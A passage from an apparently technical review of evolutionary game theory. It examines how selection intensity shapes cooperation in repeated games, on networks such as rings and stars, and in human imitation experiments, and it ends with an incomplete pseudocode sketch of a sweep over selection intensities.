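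The threshold of one half follows from the payoffs. A defector who meets win-stay lose-shift earns 1 and 0 in alternate rounds, because its partner keeps switching between cooperation and defection. If the cost is above 1/2, the defector's average of 1/2 exceeds the 1 − cost that two win-stay lose-shift players each earn when they meet. Changing β doesn't move this threshold, since it doesn't affect who earns more.

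In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that in all but the smallest populations, generous strategies resist replacement and can replace uncooperative members of the same mathematical family, the zero-determinant strategies. But Tkadlec and colleagues count this study among those in which high cooperation requires a benefit of more than twice the cost.

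Rare mutation explains much of the gap between Nowak's results and the earlier ones. Even with 1,000 players and β = 100, his population spent more time defecting than cooperating when μ was below 0.0001, so the results agree where the conditions overlap. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, likewise found that the mutation rate can shift a population between cooperation and defection.

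Population size accounts for at least part of the difference between Nowak's results and those of Tkadlec and colleagues. For a cost of about 0.95 and memory-two strategies, Nowak found a median cooperation rate of 54% with 100 players, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. Neither rare mutation nor β can explain the difference, because both studies let mutants arrive often and used a β of 10 with the same payoff scale.

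It is harder to say how much the choice of mutants contributes. When Nowak drew mutants uniformly from the strategy space, many games that had reached the maximum payoff no longer did. With 1,000 players and μ = 0.01, ten mutants appear per generation. Under his usual rule, one in 81 memory-one mutants is the strictest possible tit-for-tat, so one appears about every eight generations. If all probabilities are equally likely, a mutant within 0.01 of tit-for-tat in all four probabilities appears about once in ten million generations. Less exact reciprocators may suffice when the cost of cooperation is low, but at a cost of 0.99 a reactive strategy can resist defectors only if it cooperates less than 1% of the time after its opponent defects.

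Nowak's runs for this comparison lasted one million generations, which may have been too short for the right strategies to appear among evenly drawn mutants. Cooperation might therefore not be rare in the long run. He also varied the choice of mutants only at β = 10, so we don't know whether the best range of β would be the same without the bias.

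## Cooperation on networks

In a well-mixed population, cooperators in a one-shot donation game do worse than defectors at every β. Repeated play can change this, and so can a network, where individuals play only with their neighbours and strategies spread only between neighbours. Cooperators then form clusters, so they have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. Whether this is enough for cooperation to succeed depends on the update rule, how cooperators distribute their benefits, and β.

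Most of the theory uses one of two update rules. Under death-birth updating, a randomly chosen individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with probability proportional to its fecundity, exp(β × payoff). *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also interprets this as social learning, in which a random person reconsiders their strategy and adopts a neighbour's, preferring neighbours who do well. Under birth-death updating, one individual from the whole population reproduces, with probability proportional to its fecundity, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

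Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) point out in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* that birth-death and death-birth updating differ only in the order of events. Yet structure can make cooperation succeed under death-birth updating, while the standard result is that it never does under birth-death updating. Zukewich and colleagues find this troubling because natural populations don't strictly follow either order.

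### Why the benefit must exceed the number of neighbours

In a regular network, everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues showed in 2006 that in a large regular network with death-birth updating, weak selection favours cooperation if

benefit / cost > k

Here a cooperator pays the cost once for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives the full benefit.

The rule follows from how often cooperators and defectors are neighbours, which under weak selection depends almost entirely on drift. If a share x of the population cooperates and each individual has k neighbours, a defector's neighbour is a cooperator with probability x(k − 2)/(k − 1), according to *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*. For a cooperator's neighbour, this probability is higher by 1/(k − 1).

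When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place, both were neighbours of the individual who died, so both received the same from it. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them. The cooperator therefore receives one more benefit than the defector but bears the cost of helping all k of its neighbours, so its average payoff is higher if the benefit is more than k times the cost.

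Under birth-death updating, a strategy spreads only when an individual replaces a neighbour who uses the other strategy, so the relevant comparison is between a cooperator and a neighbouring defector. The cooperator still has one extra cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector receives a benefit from the cooperator itself. These benefits cancel, leaving the cooperator's payoff lower by k costs, however large the benefit is. The same reasoning applies to the Fermi rule, under which an individual compares itself with a neighbour.

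*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* proves a more general version for weak selection. If every individual on a network is equally likely to be replaced when payoffs don't matter, birth-death updating gives the same condition for success as a well-mixed population. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that on regular networks, birth-death updating does not favour cooperation from any starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

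### The ring at every intensity

The simplest regular network is a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. The descendants of a single mutant form an unbroken block, so the number of cooperators is enough to describe the state of the population, and the fixation formula applies at any β.

Take death-birth updating with payoffs summed over both neighbours, and suppose that cooperators and defectors each form a block of at least three. The population changes only when someone at the edge of a block dies. If the defector at the edge dies, its neighbours are a cooperator who earns benefit − 2 × cost and a defector who earns nothing. If the cooperator at the edge dies, its neighbours are a cooperator who earns 2 × benefit − 2 × cost and a defector who earns the benefit. In both cases the cooperator is ahead by benefit − 2 × cost, so the ratio of losses to gains is

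γ = exp(−β(benefit − 2 × cost))

Blocks of one or two have slightly different ratios. Multiplying the ratios for all states gives

ρ_C / ρ_D = exp(β[(N − 4) × benefit − (2N − 4) × cost])

where ρ_C and ρ_D are the fixation probabilities of a lone cooperator and a lone defector. Cooperators are therefore more abundant at every positive β if benefit/cost exceeds (2N − 4)/(N − 4). This is 2.67 for 10 individuals and 2.04 for 100, and it approaches k = 2 as the ring grows. On the ring, then, the weak-selection rule gives the right ranking at any intensity.

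A lone cooperator earns less than the defectors around it, so as the intensity of selection β rises, its chance of taking over eventually falls below the neutral benchmark of 1/N, as in a coordination game.

With birth-death updating or the Fermi rule, and payoffs averaged over the two neighbours, the same calculation gives

ρ_C / ρ_D = exp(−β[benefit + cost × (N − 1)])

This is the same result as for a well-mixed population. The update rule thus determines which strategy is ahead on the ring, and β determines only the size of its lead.

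### Random gifts and average gifts

These calculations treat a cooperator's gifts as fixed amounts, but someone may help one neighbour today and another tomorrow. McAvoy and colleagues compared two versions of a game in which each cooperator bears a single fixed cost. The cooperator splits the benefit equally among its neighbours in one version and gives it all to one neighbour, chosen at random each time, in the other. The expected payoffs are the same, and under weak selection, replacing random payoffs with their averages does not change the result on any network.

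At higher β this replacement can reverse the conclusion. The table shows the share of time that a ring of 10 spends in full cooperation under their model when mutation is rare, with death-birth updating, a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1.

| β | Benefit split equally | Benefit to one random neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 76% |
| 1 | 98% | 70% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 26% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 0.6% |

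When a cooperator at the edge of a block dies, its two neighbours compete for its place. If the dead cooperator split its benefit equally between them, the cooperating neighbour usually wins because it also has a cooperator on its other side. If it gave everything to one of them at random, that neighbour nearly always wins at high β, whichever strategy it uses, so the block shrinks about half the time. When a defector at the edge dies, the outcome also depends on chance, because the neighbouring cooperator may or may not have received a gift.

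Raising β therefore no longer helps the block grow, but it still harms the lone mutant, who loses payoff by cooperating and has no cooperating neighbour to benefit from. Cooperators fall behind near β = 1.5, although a model with average payoffs would predict that stronger selection always helps them.

Average payoffs are sufficient at low β because the chance of winning a contest is then nearly linear in the payoff difference. At high β, the chance depends mainly on which player has the higher payoff, and that can't be determined from the averages.

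### A star with one hub

All positions on a ring are equivalent, but a star has a single hub linked to N − 1 leaves, which have no links to each other. McAvoy and colleagues used the star to question the consensus that birth-death updating never favours cooperation. Each cooperator again pays a fixed cost and splits its benefit equally among its neighbours, so a cooperating leaf gives its whole benefit to the hub, while a cooperating hub gives each leaf 1/(N − 1) of its benefit.

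The next table applies their formulas to a population of 10, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Mutants are equally likely to appear at any position.

| β | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone defector takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| 0.2 | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| 0.3 | 15.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 9.8% |

Weak selection opposes cooperation, as the consensus predicts. In a middle range of β, cooperators do better than both the benchmark and defectors, but at β = 1 they again do worse than both.

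This pattern results from the hub's high payoff. A cooperating hub with three cooperating leaves receives 15 and gives up 1, for a net payoff of 14, while no leaf's payoff exceeds about 0.6. Under birth-death updating, the hub competes with the whole population to reproduce, and it is usually chosen once β is about 0.3 or more. Its offspring can only replace leaves, so they gradually take the place of the remaining defectors.

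Cooperators need luck to reach that position. A mutant cooperator on a leaf bears the cost and gives its whole benefit to the defecting hub. To succeed, it has to place an offspring on the hub before the hub's offspring replaces it. The chance of this falls from 90% at β = 0 to 60% at β = 0.3 and 2% at β = 1. Once the hub and one leaf cooperate, cooperators' chance of taking over rises from 12% to 28% and 78% at the same intensities. Both stages are reasonably likely at β = 0.3, but the first hardly ever succeeds at β = 1.

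A defector's success also depends on whether it appears at the hub. At high β, a defector there receives the whole benefit from every leaf and almost always takes over, whereas one on a leaf soon disappears. A defector's overall chance of taking over therefore approaches 10%, the chance of appearing at the hub.

The middle range depends on the fixed cost. In the usual donation game, a cooperating hub incurs a cost for every neighbour and gives each the full benefit. McAvoy and colleagues found that a lone cooperator here stays below the benchmark at every β they considered. Even with a fixed cost, a larger benefit doesn't always help cooperation. At any given positive β, a cooperator's chance of taking over approaches zero as the benefit grows without limit, because the first cooperating leaf makes the defecting hub increasingly successful.

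### Larger stars and the origin of mutants

If mutations happen during reproduction, mutants appear where offspring are placed. In an all-defector star, all individuals reproduce equally often and most offspring come from leaves, so nearly all mutants start at the hub. In an all-cooperator star, the hub produces almost all offspring unless β is small, so mutant defectors start on leaves. This difference in starting position can by itself change which strategy has the higher fixation probability. In the usual donation game, cooperators then have a higher fixation probability than defectors at high β, although both probabilities are below their neutral values.

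With this kind of mutation and 2,000 individuals, McAvoy and colleagues found that a cooperator's chance of taking over peaks at nearly 140 times its neutral value. The neutral value is only about 1 in 2 million, rather than 1/N (1 in 2,000), because a mutant at the hub is almost certain to lose its place to the offspring of a leaf before it can spread. The peak is therefore about 1 in 14,000, still well below 1/N. The factor of 140 reflects the poor starting position as much as the benefit of a suitable β.

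Cooperators still have a large advantage over defectors at that intensity, because a mutant defector on a leaf has almost no chance against a hub with 1,998 cooperating leaves. A population that reached full cooperation would stay there, but on average 14,000 mutants would have to appear before the population reached it.

The large star also has the two-peaked curve that is impossible in a well-mixed population. By the paper's formulas, the higher peak is near β = 0.95 and comes mainly from mutants that start on leaves. The lower peak is near β = 2.1 and comes mainly from mutants that start at the hub. The leaf mutants' peak occurs at weaker selection because a leaf mutant's gift goes entirely to the hub, its main competitor, while a hub mutant spreads its gift over all the leaves. The chance of taking over does not fall below its neutral value again until near β = 6.9.

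These results for the star refute the general claim that birth-death updating rules out cooperation, which was based on weak selection and regular networks. But a star is an extreme case, so we can't infer how often ordinary networks have an intermediate range of selection intensities that favours cooperation.

### Weak-selection predictions on irregular networks

For networks of any shape, theorists have a compact weak-selection result called the structure-coefficient theorem. It states that selection raises the abundance of A above one half if

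σa + b > c + σd

where a, b, c and d are the payoffs of a general two-strategy game. The coefficient σ depends on the network, the update rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. McAvoy and Wakeley (2022), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, worked out how to calculate such coefficients for any network, and extended the theorem to games in which payoffs depend on a player's position.

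They then compared the predictions with simulations of death-birth updating on two random networks of 50 individuals, each run for 100 million generations at β = 0.05. On the network with a few highly connected hubs, cooperators who split a fixed benefit could be more abundant than defectors even with a benefit of 0.9 and a cost of 1, provided mutation was rare enough. As in the star, a cooperating hub receives benefits from many neighbours but incurs the cost only once.

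The simulations agreed well with the theory, and even better at β = 0.01. McAvoy and Wakeley describe their results as qualitatively robust beyond weak selection. In a population of 50, a β of 0.05 means that Nβ is 2.5, so the test goes beyond the strict weak-selection limit. But in the star of 10, raising β from 0.02 to 0.1 reversed the ranking, even though Nβ only reached 1. Agreement on two networks with one update rule is therefore weak evidence about other networks or rules.

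### How the effect of a network depends on β

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, studied how the intensity of selection, β, affects cooperation across many games. They fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0, and varied the other two payoffs to cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Snowdrift game. They simulated the Fermi rule at β = 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on two kinds of network: a lattice with eight neighbours per player, and a network with hubs and an average of eight neighbours per player. Half of the players cooperated at the start.

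At high β, the networks strongly affected cooperation, but the effect depended on the game. Lattices mainly promoted cooperation in the Stag Hunt, where clusters of cooperators can form and grow. Networks with hubs mainly promoted it in the Snowdrift game, because neighbours soon copy a hub's strategy, which lowers the hub's payoff if it defects and raises it if it cooperates. As β fell, these effects became weaker and more similar between the two games.

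Theory for weak selection explains the similarity. In a large random regular network, the population behaves like a well-mixed one playing a slightly different game. The network adds an amount Δ to the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector and subtracts it from the defector's payoff. For the Fermi rule,

Δ = (S − T + 1) / (k − 2)

where S is the cooperator's original payoff in that encounter and T the defector's. Games with the same S − T therefore get the same adjustment.

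When k = 8, a Stag Hunt with S = −0.2 and T = 0.4 and a Snowdrift game with S = 0.6 and T = 1.2 both have a Δ of about 0.067. In the Stag Hunt, the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread falls from 25% to 17%. In the Snowdrift game, the stable share of cooperators rises from 75% to 83%. The network shifts both equilibria by the same amount, but at high β, Roca and colleagues found that its effects differed between the games and were often opposite.

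In every Prisoner's Dilemma, S − T + 1 is zero or negative, so a regular network gives cooperators no advantage under the Fermi rule when selection is weak. Simulations at lower noise give different results. Szabó and Tőke had restricted their analysis of the square lattice to noise levels K below 1 (β above 1). *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, by Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, later mapped the outcome for combinations of noise and the temptation to defect. It used three lattices with four neighbours per player, so differences between the maps reflect the arrangement of links, not their number. On each map, a boundary separates a region where cooperators and defectors coexist from one where only defectors survive.

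*Cooperation in noisy case* (Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki) reports the same two outcomes on random regular networks with four neighbours. Changing the noise alone can move the population across the boundary between them, and the share of cooperators then falls continuously to zero. The weak-selection formula predicts that defectors win every Prisoner's Dilemma on such networks, so an analysis limited to weak selection would miss the region of coexistence.

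The network's effect on cooperation also depends on players responding to payoffs by copying a neighbour. Roca and colleagues report that when players instead choose the best reply to their current neighbours, the network makes almost no difference, except in the Stag Hunt on regular lattices.

### What recent work has tested

Theorists still derive most general results for networks under weak selection, but they differ in how thoroughly they check those results. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* studies games that change with the players' behaviour, so that two neighbours who both cooperate play a more valuable game next time. On a network with hubs and death-birth updating, cooperation in a fixed donation game requires a benefit of about 9.9 times the cost. If mutual cooperation raises the benefit by an amount equal to the cost, the higher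 of the two benefits needs to be only about 6.8 times the cost. In the Snowdrift game, the same kind of change makes cooperation harder.

The paper derives these thresholds for weak selection and confirms them by simulation at β = 0.01. In further simulations under strong selection, changing games still helped cooperation in the donation game and hindered it in the Snowdrift game. This is evidence that the direction of each effect holds beyond weak selection, but not that the thresholds do.

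The 2024 work on multiplayer games that gave the neighbour probabilities above also derives its equations for weak selection. It applies them to cooperators, defectors and punishers on regular networks to calculate how strong punishment must be to eliminate defectors or start a cycle among the three strategies. The predictions agree qualitatively with phase diagrams from earlier simulations at higher β. This agreement is a useful check because rankings of three strategies can easily change with β, but it covers only games that already had such diagrams.

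Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes*, study populations in which cooperators in some places can provide larger benefits than those in others. With death-birth updating on rings and square lattices, the benefit-to-cost rule stays the same to first order in β if one uses the average benefit. However, compared with a uniform environment, grouping the high-benefit places together raises cooperators' chance of taking over by up to about 8% on a ring and 4% on a lattice, while alternating high-benefit and low-benefit places lowers it by about 5%.

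Kargaran and colleagues trace these differences to terms of second and higher order in β, which matter more as selection gets stronger. Their analysis assumes weak selection, so it doesn't show whether the unchanged rule would hold at higher β. In their simulations, when rich and poor places form separate regions, a population can stay partly cooperative for so long that neither strategy takes over within a billion time steps, even when the benefit is well above the threshold.

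## How strongly people respond to payoff differences

A reversal at some value of β matters for human behaviour only if people copy each other with roughly that intensity. To estimate realistic values, some researchers record individual decisions in an experiment and measure how the chance of switching strategies depends on payoffs. Others look for the β at which a model reproduces people's average behaviour, but this is much weaker evidence about how people copy.

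### Measuring β from individual decisions

To estimate β directly, an experimenter needs to know which payoffs each player saw and whether the player then switched. If p is the probability of switching, the Fermi rule implies

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β × (role model's payoff − own payoff)

so β is the slope of a straight line, which logistic regression can estimate. Adding a constant to the line allows for players who are reluctant to switch even when payoffs are equal.

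Players don't reveal whom they compared themselves with, so the analyst has to assume a role model, usually the best-paid neighbour who acted differently. Players also sometimes switch spontaneously rather than by imitation, which is the human counterpart of mutation. Analysts can estimate this separately from switches made when a player and all its neighbours have just done the same thing, because the player then has no different action to copy.

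*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) applied this method to 400 biology students in groups of 16. In each of 25 rounds, every student chose to cooperate or defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma with four others, their neighbours, at once. In each game, mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10, while a lone defector got €0.40 and a lone cooperator nothing. This is a donation game with a benefit of €0.30 and a cost of €0.10, with €0.10 added to every payoff. After each round, students saw their neighbours' actions and total earnings. The neighbours stayed the same throughout in 15 of the groups (240 students) and changed every round in the other ten.

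The estimate, β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro earned in a round, comes from 4,315 decisions in which a student with fixed neighbours had at least one neighbour who had acted differently. At this value, a student who saw someone earn €0.40 more, the cost of cooperating with four partners, would switch 62% of the time. Spontaneous switching was far more common than most models assume. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched 25% of the time (1,400 cases), and cooperators surrounded by cooperators 28% of the time (45 cases).

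The figure of 1.20 partly reflects a difference between cooperators and defectors. When players compared themselves with someone using the other strategy, the defector had usually earned more. At equal payoffs, defectors switched with a probability of 31%, compared with 53% for cooperators. The single curve has no constant to account for defectors' greater reluctance to switch, so the difference makes its slope steeper. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, both slopes were lower, at 0.67 for cooperators and 0.99 for defectors.

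Spontaneous switching biases the estimate in the other direction, because random switches flatten the fitted curve. Suppose a quarter of decisions are switches whatever the payoffs and another quarter are decisions to stay whatever the payoffs. Only the remaining half depend on payoffs, so the curve for those decisions must be twice as steep as the fitted one at small payoff differences. A modeller who takes β from such a fit and then adds spontaneous switching counts the same randomness twice.

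Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data with a constant in the line. They estimated β at 0.15 for fixed neighbours and 0.17 for changing ones, not a significant difference. They don't state the payoff unit. If it is the ten-cent unit shown on students' displays, these values correspond to 1.5 and 1.7 per euro, close to the original estimate. Their fitted rate of spontaneous switching starts at 45% to 49% and falls to about 14% by the last round.

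These data can't show whether the neighbours' earnings caused the switches. To find out, Grujić and Lenaerts (*Do people imitate when making decisions?*, 2020) showed neighbours' earnings to 80 participants, while another 64 saw only their neighbours' actions. The participants, mostly students in Brussels, played 50 rounds with four fixed neighbours. The game had a benefit of 5 points and a cost of 1, and each point was worth €0.02.

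The slope was 0.064 per point when participants could see their neighbours' earnings and 0.026 when they could not. Participants could not respond to earnings they could not see, so the second slope must reflect something else, such as a reaction to their own earnings. Seeing neighbours' earnings therefore accounts for about 60% of the first slope. This is the best evidence here that people respond to what others earn, but it is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the analysis treats every decision as independent even though the decisions came from only nine groups, whose members influenced one another.

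### The estimates on a common scale

The table converts the slopes into three units. The last two columns use payoffs averaged over the four games, as in most of the earlier examples.

| Estimate | Per euro earned in a round | If the cost of cooperating is 1 | If the benefit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 analysis | 1.2 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 2012 analysis of the same data, assuming ten-cent units | 1.5–1.7 | 0.60–0.68 | 1.8–2.0 |
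| 2020 experiment, earnings shown | 3.2 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| 2020 experiment, earnings hidden | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

The 2020 estimate is the highest per euro but the lowest relative to the cost of cooperating, leaving aside the case with hidden earnings. The estimates from the two experiments are closest when payoffs are measured in units of the benefit. People may judge earnings relative to the stakes of the game rather than in absolute money, but two experiments are too few to tell. Until someone varies the stakes, these values can be applied only roughly to other games.

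At these values, a single comparison is close to random, but selection is still too strong for weak-selection formulas to apply. In a well-mixed group of 16 with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and β = 0.48, a lone cooperator is about 5,600 times less likely to take over than a lone defector. Traulsen and colleagues likewise conclude that results derived for weak selection may not always apply to people.

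The estimates look low for repeated games. Nowak's simulations used a benefit of 1, so the last column of the table applies. With 1,000 players and a cost of 0.95, cooperation did best at β between roughly 10 and 5,000, well above the column's 1.3 to 2.0. But the experiments measured responses to a single round's earnings. If people compared totals over ten rounds with the same sensitivity per euro, the effective β would be ten times higher and would reach that range. The experiments also recorded switches between actions rather than strategies, and a tit-for-tat player who retaliates changes its action without changing its strategy.

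In the compulsory public goods game with punishment, defectors overtook punishers near β = 0.05. Matching the estimates to that game by either the cost or the benefit of contributing gives a β between about 0.5 and 1.7, far above the value at which defectors took over. If mutation were rare, a population whose members copied one another the way these students did would consist almost entirely of defectors.

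But mutation is not rare in these experiments. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that a quarter of all revisions are random choices among the three strategies. Under the equation for the expected change, a large population then settles at about 43% cooperators, 34% punishers and 22% defectors. Defectors come last because random choice keeps supplying punishers to fine them, and cooperators come first because they don't pay for the fines. The measured rate of spontaneous switching can therefore affect the ranking more than the exact β does. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that much of the theory has focused on low mutation rates.

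Spontaneous switching also weakens the effect of networks, because it breaks up clusters of cooperators. Grujić and colleagues simulated their fitted rules on lattices of up to 10,000 players and found no more cooperation with fixed neighbours than with changing ones. The 2020 experiment used a benefit-to-cost ratio of five, which exceeds the number of neighbours, and Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45% to 60% cooperation based on earlier work. Cooperation started at 50% and fell to around 30% within about ten rounds.

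### Choosing β to match average behaviour

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum of money to a responder, who accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. In experiments, average offers are typically between 30% and 50% of the sum, and the average minimum that responders demand is between 20% and 35%.

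*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) simulates a population of 100 in which each strategy consists of an offer and a minimum demand. It uses the Moran process with exponential fitness, and mutants pick both numbers at random between 0 and 1. When the intensity of selection, β, is very low, the average offer and demand are both about one half, and at high β both approach zero. Demands fall faster than offers as β rises, so over some range of β both averages match the experiments. One representative setting is a mutation rate of 1% and a β of about 0.16, with the sum of money set to 1.

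Rejecting low offers can benefit a player in this model because it hurts the other player more. Suppose someone who offers and demands 40% meets someone who offers and demands 30%. The second player accepts the first one's offer, so the first keeps 60% and the second gets 40%. The first player rejects the second one's offer, so neither gets anything from it. The fairer player earns more in total, which helps its strategy when only two strategies compete. When frequent mutation keeps many strategies present, a generous offer helps too, because more of the demanding responders accept it.

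Rand and colleagues show that the most common strategy is itself fair, so the averages are high not only because random mutants pull them towards one half. In the limit of weak selection, the most common strategy offers and demands one third if Nμ is at most 1. As mutation becomes more frequent, its offer rises towards one half and its demand falls towards zero.

Even so, the match is weak evidence about the true β. The average offer falls smoothly from one half to zero, so it must equal the observed offers at some β, and the same is true of demands. Matching both at once is a stricter test, but the experimental ranges are wide. The matching β also rises with the mutation rate and falls with population size, so it can't be determined from the averages unless both are known. Its value of about 0.16 is roughly a tenth of the estimates from individual switching, with the benefit as the unit.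 The gap may be partly due to the assumed mutation rate of 1%, which is far below the rates of spontaneous switching in the experiments.

The model matches the spread of behaviour less well. It produces a wider range of offers than people do, including offers above one half, which hardly anyone makes in most experiments.

Rand and colleagues also tested the direction of their predictions in an online ultimatum game with 140 people. Participants who found it less clear who was successful in their daily lives made higher offers and demands, as the model predicts for people who learned under a low β. Those who considered first impressions less reliable, a proxy for a high mutation rate, made higher offers but not higher demands. Both results fit the model, but they are correlations with answers to two survey questions and do not estimate β.

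In *Generosity motivated by acceptance*, Zisis, Di Guida and colleagues (2015) matched β to behaviour in the anticipation game. One player, the dictator, divides 10 units with a receiver, who can refuse to play after seeing the dictator's last three donations. In the experiment, 292 students played 30 rounds. Dictators gave an average of 2.2 units when receivers had no choice, 4.2 when receivers could refuse, and 3.5 when receivers saw the past donations only half the time.

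The researchers used the Fermi rule with rare mutation and raised the intensity of selection, β, step by step until the model's average donation fell below the observed one. The same range of β fitted all versions of the game. This is better evidence than a match to a single average, because a value chosen for one version predicted the results of the others.

The distributions again failed to match, because the model spread donations too widely. When receivers saw past donations only half of the time, the most common donation was 1 or 2 units in the model but 3 or 4 among the students. Zisis and colleagues came closer by letting a dictator's success depend partly on being accepted in the next round. The more weight they gave to the future, the higher β had to be to produce the same average donation. The β obtained by matching therefore depends on which motives the model includes. A model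 that omits foresight can produce the same average generosity with a low β, through random copying.

McAvoy and colleagues cite both studies as cases in which intermediate intensities reproduce experimental findings. The studies show that such models can generate realistic averages, but not that people imitate in this way, since neither recorded who switched strategies after seeing whose payoff. In *Reactive Versus Anticipative Decision Making in a Novel Gift-Giving Game*, Fernández Domingos, Burguillo and Lenaerts similarly say that evolutionary models of this kind don't show which mental processes produce people's choices.

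### Do people copy payoffs at all?

Some researchers argue that people in these experiments respond to what others do, not to what others earn. In the data from the 400 students, about 75% of choices matched the previous action of the best-paid neighbour. But defection almost always paid best, so anyone who defected appeared to be imitating that neighbour. When Grujić and colleagues randomly reassigned neighbours in the data 10,000 times, the share of matching choices was only slightly lower. The difference was statistically significant, but they report no significant difference for the same test on an earlier experiment with a larger network.

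Under an alternative rule called moody conditional cooperation, players ignore payoffs and choose based on their own last action and how many of their neighbours cooperated. Grujić and colleagues estimated from a fitted line that students who had just cooperated did so again 20% of the time if no neighbour had cooperated and 55% if all four had. For students who had just defected, the estimated chance of cooperating fell from 22% with no cooperating neighbours to 14% with four.

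Payoff-based rules predict the same pattern, though. Each cooperating neighbour raises a player's earnings, whether the player cooperated or defected. A player with more cooperating neighbours therefore has less reason to switch, so cooperators keep cooperating and defectors keep defecting. The pattern alone can't distinguish conditional cooperation from a response to payoffs.

Hiding the neighbours' payoffs is a better way to separate the two explanations. An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel found no difference between showing players each neighbour's payoff and showing them only the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Grujić and Lenaerts reply that players could compare payoffs in both cases. In their own experiment, hiding the payoffs weakened the link between the payoff gap and switching, which would not be expected if players ignored payoffs. They acknowledge that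 seeing someone earn more might provoke an emotional reaction rather than a deliberate decision to copy. The moody pattern also appeared in both of their treatments, so people may well use a mixture of rules.

If people ignored payoffs entirely, β would not help explain their choices. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) studied players who respond only to what their neighbours do, and found that cooperation drops to a low but positive level on every kind of network. They restrict this conclusion to models of human behaviour in social dilemmas.

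People may also respond to their own payoffs without looking at anyone else's. In aspiration-based updating, a player switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (aspiration − own payoff)))

so it usually keeps a strategy that pays more than it hoped for and abandons one that pays less. This could explain why switching still rose with the payoff gap when participants couldn't see their neighbours' earnings, since players who earned little tended to have a larger gap.

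Du, Wu and colleagues, in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, compared this rule with imitation. In pairwise games with two strategies, weak selection favours the same strategy under both rules, whatever the aspiration level. So, at least at low β, risk dominance ranks the strategies even when people don't imitate.

In larger groups, imitation and aspiration can favor different strategies. Suppose that in groups of three, A earns 4 more than B when exactly one of the other two members uses A, and 3 less otherwise. Under imitation with rare mutation and weak selection, the population drifts through all proportions of A and B, so groups with zero, one or two other A players count equally. The payoff differences add up to −3 + 4 − 3 = −2, so B is more abundant. Under aspiration, players switch almost independently, which keeps the population near an even split.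 Groups with exactly one other A player are then twice as common as each other kind, so the weighted sum is −3 + 8 − 3 = 2 and A is more abundant. In numerical tests on several group games, Du and colleagues found that the condition for aspiration also predicted the more abundant strategy well under stronger selection.

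## How robustness checks across intensities are carried out

Experiments on imitation give only rough estimates of β, and only for the few games studied in the laboratory. Anyone who applies a model elsewhere has to check whether its conclusion holds over a range of intensities. The standard check is a sweep, which repeats the calculation at many values of β to show where the ranking of the strategies changes.

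### The steps of a sweep

The modeller first fixes the scale of the payoffs by deciding whether to sum or average them and choosing a unit, such as the cost of cooperating. In Nowak's model, for example, each player starts m games and takes part in 2m on average. Nowak sums each player's payoffs but divides the difference between two players' totals by 2m in the Fermi rule, so that increasing m doesn't also strengthen selection.

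Payoffs begin to outweigh drift when Nβ times a payoff difference reaches about 1, and they determine nearly every comparison once β times the difference is well above 1. The range of β should therefore start well below 1/(N × largest difference) and end well above 1/(smallest difference). For 50 players and payoff differences between 0.1 and 1, it should start well below 0.02 and end well above 10. Because this range covers several orders of magnitude, it makes sense to space the values evenly on a logarithmic scale.

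At each β the modeller calculates the strategies' abundances, using the rare-mutation chain if mutations are rare and the full process or a simulation if they are not. A plot of the abundances against β shows where the curves cross. If the strategies rank differently at two neighbouring values of β, the curves cross at least once between them, and repeatedly halving the interval locates a crossing. The modeller then repeats the sweep with other population sizes, mutation rates and imitation rules.

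For three strategies, the chain needs only a few lines of code:

```
LOGSUMEXP(L):
    m = largest entry of L
    return m + ln( sum of exp(x − m) over all x in L )

LOGRHO(k → i, β, N):                # one i mutant among k players
    t = 0;  L = [0]
    for j = 1 to N − 1:             # j players use i
        t = t − β × (π_i(j) − π_k(j))
        append t to L
    return −LOGSUMEXP(L)

SWEEP(payoffs, N, list of β values):
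    for each β:
        r(k → i) = LOGRHO(k → i, β, N) for all six ordered pairs
        for each strategy i, with k and l the other two:
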